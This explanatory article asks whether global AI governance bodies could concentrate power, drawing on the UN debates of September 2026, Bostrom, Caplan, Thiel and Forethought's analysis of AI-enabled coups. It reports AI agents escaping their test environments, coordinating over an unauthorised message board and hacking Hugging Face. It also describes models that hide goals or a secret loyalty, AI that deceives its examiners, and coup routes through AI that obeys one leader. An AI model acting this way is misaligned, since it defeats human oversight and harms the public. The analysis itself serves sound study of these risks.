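# Could global AI governance bodies concentrate power? How to judge the concern

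## What people fear, and which bodies they fear it from

Global AI governance bodies are organisations or forums through which states set, monitor or enforce rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that hold across borders. They range from expert panels that publish reports to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Supporters argue that no single country can contain the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Opponents fear that the bodies will become, or come to serve, a small group that nobody can remove from power.

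Both camps aired their views in New York in September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 22 September, US President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to extracts in Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). His government would encourage the technology and, if necessary, monitor it through the Department of Justice, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

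The next day the Security Council met on AI and international security, at France's invitation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated Trump's sentence and added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted each country's representatives to regulate for their own people, A News reported. He did not object to dialogue itself, and said the Council should share best practices that help countries build capacity at home, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported. He had told the Security Council much the same in September 2025.

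Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two leading frontier AI developers, asked the same Council for more cooperation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests. Altman wanted common standards for assessing models' capabilities and risks, quick and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for the most serious incidents.

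Both men also called on the world to make sure that the power of AI does not end up in one company or country, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that AI systems could "concentrate power in too few hands".

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, wrote that the executives were going to the UN to ask for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. The two sides were closer on the details. Nothing in Xinhua's list would let a UN official command a company, and the Center on International Cooperation noted that the Trump administration was settling a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that same week. So both sides accepted some exchange of information between governments. They disagreed about whether states should also adopt shared standards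 and checks on one another, and about what those might grow into.

### What such a body does

A body's power depends largely on which of four jobs states give it: advice, standard setting, verification or enforcement. Some bodies do several.

Advice means gathering evidence and publishing it, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025. As the September session opened, the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated over an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments can ignore a report they dislike, but advice still has some influence because a finding of danger may lead to demands for controls. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described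 the UN's effort as both assessing AI and considering possible curbs on it.

A standard is an agreed way to measure, test or report something. If two laboratories use different tests for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, nobody can compare their results. Altman's main request was for common standards, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, planned to seek a single global set when the United Kingdom leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A standard binds nobody until a legislature writes it into law or buyers and insurers insist on it, and by then the choice of test may already favour some developers over others. The people who draft a standard therefore have some power even if they cannot compel anyone.

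Verification means checking that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. The familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to confirm that material stays in peaceful use. For AI, inspectors could need access to models, records of their training, or the data centres where the training happens. States give up more under verification than under a standard, because inspectors learn things that governments and companies would rather keep secret. Inspectors can report a breach, but someone else usually decides the punishment.

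Enforcement begins when refusal carries a penalty, such as a fine, a trade sanction, the seizure of equipment or, in the extreme case, armed force. Coercive power consists of these penalties, together with inspections that a state cannot refuse. The proposals from Altman and Amodei that Xinhua listed did not go that far. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, came closer when he called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing requires developers to get permission first, so somebody must be able to stop those who don't have it. That could be a national regulator applying national law, so a call for licensing does not by itself imply an international police force.

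Leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures before the session, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, and their call has the same ambiguity. A binding measure creates a legal duty but doesn't establish who punishes a breach. That gap would matter most in any agreement to halt frontier development.

A world government would be a single authority that could compel every state, by force if needed, and that no state could leave. Advisory bodies, by contrast, cannot compel anyone. States choose whether to adopt a standard, and they usually accept verification by signing a treaty from which they can withdraw. The Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers of any existing body, but it relies on member states to supply soldiers and apply sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the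 United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a measure. Trump himself told the Assembly, in a remark about taxes, "There is no global government", which is correct as a description of the present.

Showing that a proposed body is not a world government only begins to answer its critics. A body could fall far short of world government and still do lasting harm if it controlled one thing that everybody needed, such as permission to train the most capable models.

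### Takeover, capture and pretext

The phrase "globalist scheme of control" can cover three separate fears. The first is takeover, where the body itself might take power. The second is capture, where a state or company might gain control of the body and use it. The third is pretext, where governments might use the body's existence as an excuse for wider control at home.

Trump and Kratsios voice the fear of takeover. Kratsios's version is more exact than Trump's, because his word "drift" refers to what a forum may become, whatever its founders intended. When a body gains tasks or powers beyond those its founders gave it, the process is called mandate growth. An inspectorate might begin by checking what states declare, then ask to search for what they have not declared, and then ask for penalties against states that shut it out. The investor Peter Thiel has argued a more sweeping version,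 in which fear of catastrophe leads people to accept a world state.

UN officials reject the charge. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said in 2025 that its AI initiatives were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions, according to the NBC News report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. But Gill was describing the UN's mechanisms as designed, which doesn't address the concern that they could drift from that design. Settling the matter would require evidence on how often international bodies have outgrown their mandates, and on what held back the ones that did not.

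Capture means that a body comes to serve one state, company or group instead of its founding purpose. The September speeches were more about domination of the technology than of the bodies that might govern it. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Altman told the Council that no individual, firm or government should be in a position to force its worldview on others by controlling the strongest AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, saw the biggest risk in the "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and the rest of the world.

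That could easily lead to capture. The leading developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier AI, and a body without its own experts will have to borrow theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to meet the standards their chiefs requested, so they have an obvious interest in the wording. The concern also applies to China, whose ambassador invited other countries to join a Chinese initiative for global AI governance, and to the United States. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes Kratsios speaking in 2025 of "establishing American AI as the global gold standard", an aim that a country can pursue through an international body or without one.

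A government can use even a weak international body as a pretext. If it wants to censor chatbots, watch what its citizens do with AI or shut out independent developers, it can claim that an international commitment obliges it to. Civil-liberties groups usually raise this fear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, warned that governments would use the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, to justify intrusive surveillance. None of the speakers of September 2026 clearly took up the fear. The United States warned against the use of AI to censor or repress people at a Council meeting on AI in 2023, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, but it was warning about the technology, not about treaties to govern it.

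It is hard to say how much an international excuse would add, because governments easily find domestic ones. Roytburg reports two examples from the US, neither of which rested on a global rule. Trump claimed tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies in a post rejecting Amodei's warnings, and the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The three fears call for different safeguards, some of which conflict. A body that has few staff and can act only by unanimous consent is unlikely to take over anything, but it relies on outside experts, so a company that supplies them can easily capture it. A large and independent staff resists capture better, but is also better placed to expand its own mandate. Neither design does much about pretext, which domestic constitutions, courts and legislatures have to guard against.

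### Compared with what?

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. It is common and often temporary. In wartime, for example, a government takes emergency powers, and voters, courts or parliament end them afterwards. Power is entrenched when its holders can keep it because the usual ways of removing them no longer work. These include elections, lawsuits, rival firms, refusal to obey and, between states, withdrawal from a treaty. A company with nine-tenths of a market has concentrated power, but that power is entrenched only if no competitor, regulator or group of customers could dislodge it. The more serious form of the concern about global bodies is about entrenchment, which evidence of concentration alone does not establish.

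Power can also concentrate where no global body exists. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Assembly that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", Mint reported. Kratsios sees international cooperation as a danger, but Bengio sees it as a remedy, and listed concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control among the threats that call for it.

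Trump's own view of the race with China also suggests that power could concentrate without shared rules. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote the day before his speech. If he is right, such a world may end with one winner, and other countries would have no treaty to leave and no vote to cast against it. Kratsios described a milder future, one of "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence, responsible companies that build it, and free people", as MeriTalk quoted him. Power stays spread out in that future, so a global regulator could do much more harm by concentrating it.

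Doing without such bodies carries other risks. In response to Kratsios's 2025 speech, Nonzero argued that closely guarded sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help, or from a war that grew out of the AI race. Those are good reasons to want a body, but they leave open who would end up controlling it.

The question is whether global AI governance bodies increase the danger of entrenched control compared with having no such bodies. A body that cannot compel anyone, and that its members can leave, would add little to the danger by itself, whatever its officials wanted. A body with coercive power over frontier AI might add a great deal, but it might also reduce the danger if it kept any single state or company from gaining a lead that nobody could challenge.

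## Break the concern into claims that can be tested

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Bryan Caplan and the investor Peter Thiel have each explained at length how a global authority might become permanent. All three have in mind a world government or something close to it, which is far more than Altman or Amodei asked the Security Council for, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to an inspectorate or a standards forum. The three also disagree. Bostrom gives reasons both to want and to fear strong global governance, and Thiel counts him among the people preparing the way for a one-world state.

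### Bostrom on the singleton and the vulnerable world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. A singleton can therefore arise without any treaty, and a state or company that got far enough ahead in AI might become one.

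Bostrom worries that a bad singleton might last forever. A badly run country's neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to a country that does better. A bad singleton would face none of this pressure, and surveillance might let it suppress every internal challenge too. Bostrom still thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races, which independent powers find hard to do. It could also keep one state or elite from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else, provided people set it up before anyone had such a lead.

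Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason people might want so much central power. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism solves high-stakes problems between states. Motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

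Bostrom's best-known example supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be too many, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. Governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happened. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

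If a new weapon gave a great advantage to whichever state struck first, states would need an authority that could ban the weapon and inspect for it. Watching private citizens would do little good. A pathogen that let one person kill billions would call for both measures, because a single country that refused to police its own people would endanger all the others.

The argument for mass surveillance depends a good deal on which of these cases AI resembles. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up the lead to someone less careful. This problem involves only a few parties, so checks on them might solve it without monitoring the whole population. The argument for mass surveillance would be stronger if ordinary people could use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction, or could train a dangerous model on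 common hardware.

Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology or an interest group captured a world government, its rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a surveillance system built for emergencies and kept switched off would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could turn it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. He notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control, so his argument does not by itself favour an international body.

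The best reply is to question whether the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts the trend and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's partial answer to that point is that nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, so halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Hanson's doubt is harder to answer, because Bostrom accepts that his case for stronger governance is only as good as the hypothesis is likely.

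### Caplan on a world with no outside

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), asks whether the main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were bound to fall as soon as they did or whether the world was lucky. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour by force, and they killed over 100 million civilians in that century.

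He thinks it was mostly luck. Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies defeated it. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and both systems softened only when new leaders took over. Succession was the weak point, and the outside world made it weaker because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could protect that faith by cutting off contact with foreigners, but it would then miss out on their ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

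A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and defectors would have nowhere to go. The ability to leave matters in ordinary politics too, since governments that compete for people and capital have a reason to treat their citizens well. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* likewise argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

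Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. His estimate rose to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. The estimates also fit poorly with his statement in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single country would bring a 25 per cent risk and the total risk is 5 per cent, the chance of a single country can be at most 20 per cent (since 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05). Perhaps he had in mind a loose union that would still count as many countries. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he said that readers whom the chapter made afraid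 for their own future were taking him too seriously.

Bostrom told Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan agreed that any world government would begin democratically, but said that if it later decayed, no free country would remain as a safety valve. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would keep the first mover from holding a monopoly long enough to do so.

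A simpler reply is that a body regulating frontier AI would leave countries in place, with their own elections, armies and borders. People could still emigrate, and officials could still compare one country with another. Caplan's argument applies only if the body keeps growing. He describes how that might happen with the environment, where an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency could follow the same path if AI came to be used across most of the economy, but its members would have to accept each extension of its powers, or at least fail to stop it.

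Caplan concedes that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil", but he thinks people reach that conclusion far too easily.

### Thiel on fear and consent

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis and surveillance company Palantir. He lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and in Rome in March 2026, and wrote two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe. The earlier essay, First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World*, follows writers from Francis Bacon onwards who wondered whether science would summon the Antichrist or suppress him. The later one is about Pope Benedict XVI. In the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel argues that Benedict believed he was living at the end of time and distrusted a fellow theologian's plan for a shared world ethic. Thiel's political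 argument doesn't depend on whether any of this theology is sound.

Thiel made that argument most plainly before the lectures, in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview from October 2024. Two novelists of the early 1900s had imagined a charismatic ruler of the whole world, but neither could explain why people would submit to him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb explains it. Few people would choose a global surveillance state for its own sake, but people who feared the end of the world might accept one in exchange for safety. Nothing outside such a state could check it, and nobody could leave. Promises of local control would mean little, because decisions about nuclear weapons or the climate would have to be made centrally. To stop people from building dangerous AI, he suggested, the state would have to monitor every keystroke.

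In the 2025 lectures, Thiel said that parts of such a system already existed, naming tax treaties, financial surveillance and the systems that enforce sanctions, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. He also described the United States as both the natural centre of resistance to a one-world state and the most likely place for one to begin, so his fear extends beyond the UN.

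Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observed that Thiel's Antichrist looks very much like the people who want to regulate him, and that Palantir and the AI companies in his network benefit from light regulation. This financial interest is a good reason to check his evidence, as it is with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't make him wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that the theology closes debate, because nobody can calmly discuss a rule's design with people who think its supporters serve the Antichrist. Thiel's practical advice is milder than his imagery. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should send people who deeply distrust free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because they will hold out for good terms. The same approach could work for an AI treaty.

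History supports only part of the political argument. Fear does lead countries to create international bodies, and Bostrom notes that both the League of Nations and the UN grew out of world wars. But fear has not given these bodies much power over what people feared most. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet Bostrom points out that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Eighty years of nuclear weapons have not frightened people into forming a world state, so fear of AI may not either, though an actual disaster could have a stronger effect than an imagined one.

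Fear can also concentrate power inside a country. Reason reports that Thiel spoke approvingly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse. At a festival in Aspen in June 2026, he said that Pope Leo XIV's call to regulate AI would slow only the American side of the race with China, and joked that the Pope was working for the Chinese communists. The theologian Massimo Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that this sounded to him like the mentality of people at war. An agreement that bound both the US and China would meet Thiel's objection about China, but each country would need a way to check on the other, and he fears such checks might grow into a world state.

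### Five linked claims

Put together, these arguments describe a sequence of events:

1. Fear of an AI catastrophe leads states to create a global body.
2. The body gains coercive power over frontier AI.
3. A small group gains control of the body.
4. AI removes the checks on that group.
5. Nobody can reverse the result.

Thiel mainly explains why people would consent to the body. Bostrom explains why they might give it coercive power and how an interest group could capture it, and Caplan explains why nobody could undo the result. The claim that AI could weaken checks on rulers needs separate evidence. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey, and advanced AI might do their work instead.

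Each claim needs different evidence. States have already created an AI panel at the UN, so the existence of a body is hardly in doubt. The evidence on a body's powers includes its founding documents and how often similar bodies have exceeded theirs. Whether a small group could take control depends on who appoints the leaders, who pays the staff, and who supplies the experts and computers. The claim about checks depends on what AI can do without human help and whether other people have AI of similar strength. Reversal is partly a legal question, but a country with the legal right to withdraw from a treaty could still be unable to do so if the body controlled all the hardware the country would need to operate independently.

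The whole sequence happens only if all five claims come true. Its probability is the product of the probability of each claim, given that the earlier ones have already come true:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given". The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works:

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Running product |
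|---|---|---|
| States create a body | 80% | 80% |
| It gains coercive power over frontier AI | 25% | 20% |
| A small group controls it | 20% | 4% |
| AI removes the checks on that group | 30% | 1.2% |
| Nobody can reverse the result | 50% | 0.6% |

None of the figures is tiny, but their product is about 1 in 170. Someone who finds each step plausible can easily overestimate the chance that all of them happen.

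It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. The last row gives the probability of permanent rule by a small group once that group already controls a coercive body and AI has removed the checks on it. A sceptic might enter 5 per cent instead of 50 because permanent rule sounds very unlikely in general, and the answer would then be ten times too small. The claims also tend to make one another more likely, because more people will try to capture a body with real power.

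A proposal's risk depends on how much of the sequence it would bring about by itself. Creating an advisory panel raises the 80 per cent to 100 per cent and the product to 0.75 per cent. An agency with coercive power over frontier AI from its first day would make the first two claims true at once, leaving 20% × 30% × 50%, or 3 per cent. On the same assumptions, the agency's risk is four times the panel's, a difference that a single probability for "global AI governance" would hide.

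The sequence also leaves out the danger of pretext, which does not depend on coercive power and so needs a separate estimate.

### The risk a body adds and the risk it removes

Even a correct figure of 3 per cent would not show that the world would be safer without the agency, which might also stop a state or company from entrenching itself. What matters is the difference:

Net effect = risk the body adds − risk it removes elsewhere

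Suppose that without any agency there is a 10 per cent chance that one state or company entrenches itself through AI, and that the agency would cut this chance by half. It removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 3 of its own, so the total falls from 10 per cent to 8. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. These figures are again invented:

| Assumption | Risk without the agency | Risk it removes | Risk it adds | Net effect (points) |
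|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| The agency removes only a fifth of the outside risk | 10% | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| The outside risk is lower to begin with | 4% | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| A small group is twice as likely to gain control | 10% | 5 | 6 | +1 |

In the starting case, the agency must remove at least 30 per cent of the outside risk to break even. People who consider only the risk it adds or only the risk it removes will reject or accept every such agency, whether or not it breaks even.

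A modest governance body could also reduce risk by making a much harsher one less likely later. Bostrom says governments that build a careful system of control in calm times may avoid building a cruder and more dangerous one in the panic after a disaster. He is writing about surveillance, but the point applies equally to an AI agency.

The formula covers only entrenched power. A body might also prevent pandemics or wars, and people could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of entrenchment in exchange. How much they should accept depends on values as well as evidence. Caplan, for example, suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Even if these benefits justified creating the body, its critics could still be right that it increased the risk of entrenchment.

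The disagreement between Bostrom and Caplan over technological leads affects the result. If rivals soon catch up, as Caplan expected, no state or company is likely to entrench itself through AI, and an agency has little risk to remove. The agency may have a great deal of risk to remove if a lead in AI can last, as Bostrom feared. Quick catching-up would also make it harder for a group that captured the agency to stay ahead, unless the agency could stop everyone else from training advanced models.

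## Check how AI could free a small group from needing support

Soldiers and police enforce a ruler's orders, officials run the government, and workers produce the goods and pay the taxes that support both groups. If machines took over these jobs, the people who do them now could no longer constrain a ruler by refusing to work, and a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent to rule.

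### Why rulers have needed other people

Some coups have failed within days because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, a general strike shut the city down, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

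Refusal can also work slowly. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher gives the example of Ghana, where a military government handed power back because so many parts of society disliked how it ran the country. The soldiers belonged to that society too, and the country could not function without everyone else's work.

Yet a coup needs few active supporters. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, though French troops soon restored him. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These figures come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy.

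Davidson takes his explanation from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the senior officers and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way even if everyone else prefers the old government, because they don't know how many others feel the same.

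A coup needs a few people to act and most others to stand aside. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to obey the law, so plotters rarely find even a few who will act. An AI force could take the place of those few. It could also do the work of people who later refused to cooperate, which no earlier plotter could arrange.

### AI that obeys one leader

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses advanced AI in place of human supporters. Forethought is describing AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. This AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

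Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours the average American works. One AI project might then have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The estimate is very rough, but even the low end would be a large workforce for one person to control.

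A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train AI systems to obey one person from the start. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But leaders will push for systems that obey them, often for ordinary reasons. A president who isn't planning a coup may still want staff who do as they are told.

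One of Forethought's scenarios shows how this might happen without anyone plotting it. As tension with a rival power rises, the military rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

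Courts and legislatures could object, and armed forces have their own reasons for caution. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army under the president's sole control would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it, because its drafters never considered the possibility. He also expects a president to argue that military machines have always followed their operators' commands. Forethought adds that people who see an immediate danger of losing a war may dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative.

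Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that nobody else could install software on the government's robots. An opposition party's AI might give excellent advice but would have no legal authority to act on it. Equal access to AI therefore offers little protection if one person commands all the robots.

This is the most convincing part of the argument because it requires neither secrecy nor a technical lead. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis. The main obstacle is political, since the armed forces must first replace many people with machines, and the leader must win a public argument about whom the machines obey. Opponents would have time to see the danger but might still lose.

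### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly favouring one person. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. If AI systems had replaced a company's human researchers, its chief executive could order those systems to pass a hidden loyalty on to later ones, some of which might end up in the armed forces. Tests at the time of purchase might come too late to detect that loyalty.

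Davidson himself has several doubts about this possibility. He told AXRP that a company would have found it very hard to get away with building in such a loyalty in 2025, when models still behaved erratically. Somebody might discover the loyalty years later by running a new test on an old model, and employees or training records might reveal the plot sooner. Military equipment would also be difficult to tamper with, because hundreds of specialised systems would control it rather than copies of one chatbot, and contractors would review the designs. Armed forces already look for this kind of tampering because they fear foreign spies.

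Filan suggested that the plotters might be afraid to go ahead. If a company can hide a loyalty in its AI, then an AI can deceive its examiners, so the company should worry that the AI is also hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not persuaded, because a company could know exactly which deception it had trained into the AI and could keep better tests for itself than any outside examiner had. But he accepted that a company with this worry would hesitate to push its AI into the armed forces, which a coup would require.

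A president who openly demands loyal AI systems faces none of these technical problems. Hidden loyalties therefore seem less likely than open ones, at least while several developers have similar abilities and can check one another's work. If one developer were far ahead, others might lack the expertise to audit its systems. Forethought counts this as a reason not to merge frontier AI development into a single project.

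### Access that nobody else has

If everyone had equally capable AI, different groups could keep one another in check. But a few people might have much better systems than everyone else, and use them to plan a campaign, break into computer networks or design weapons. Forethought describes two ways this could happen. Rising costs, faster progress by the leader or a government decision to centralise development might leave fewer organisations at the frontier. Fewer people within those organisations might also be able to use the best models.

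AI companies already give some people more access than others. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its own staff and selected outside organisations. It wanted partners such as Apple and Google to strengthen their defences before other developers caught up. This was a sensible precaution, but it let a private company decide who could defend themselves first.

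One objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly, and Forethought's own figures partly support it. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so other developers could often match a frontier model within a year or two. At that rate, and with computing prices unchanged, a model that cost $900 million to train would cost $100 million two years later. The number of groups near the frontier had also grown. A dataset of the most expensive models included four groups between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that.

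Forethought replies that a lag of a few months could matter far more once AI does the research that improves AI. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will deliver three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic. A developer four months behind would then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The leader might also extend its advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

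The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much automated research would speed up progress. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a career advice organisation, accepts that such a feedback loop might never start, or might fizzle out and let rivals catch up. Exclusive access would then be short-lived. But a leader who already commanded loyal machines could still use them, even if rivals had equally good models.

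Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse. A head of state with sole access to an AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army and whether enough were in place. A company could use superior research systems to give an AI system a hidden loyalty that outsiders could not find.

### From an advantage to a coup

A group with some of these advantages would still have to take control of a state. Forethought distinguishes four routes that use military AI:

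- A leader orders a coup, and the armed forces' AI systems obey because their designers gave that person's orders too much weight.
- The systems answer to someone outside the chain of command because of a hidden loyalty.
- A group with much better hacking tools breaks into many systems at once, disables some and takes over the rest.
- A group secretly builds a force of its own.

Only the last route would work in a country whose armed forces had not yet deployed such machines. Hacking would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the machines, because they might then share the same flaws.

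Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to the law. Several competing manufacturers would also have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if a single company's AI designed all the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with others.

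A secret private army would take time to build because it needs factories, materials and testing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but predicts slower gains wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. But mass production would be hard to hide.

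The authors respond that a small force can win if others stay out of the way, and that a factory making ordinary drones might switch to weapons quickly and discreetly. But Davidson told AXRP that this route relies on the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. He thought people with exclusive access to AI would more likely use it to get systems loyal to them into the existing armed forces.

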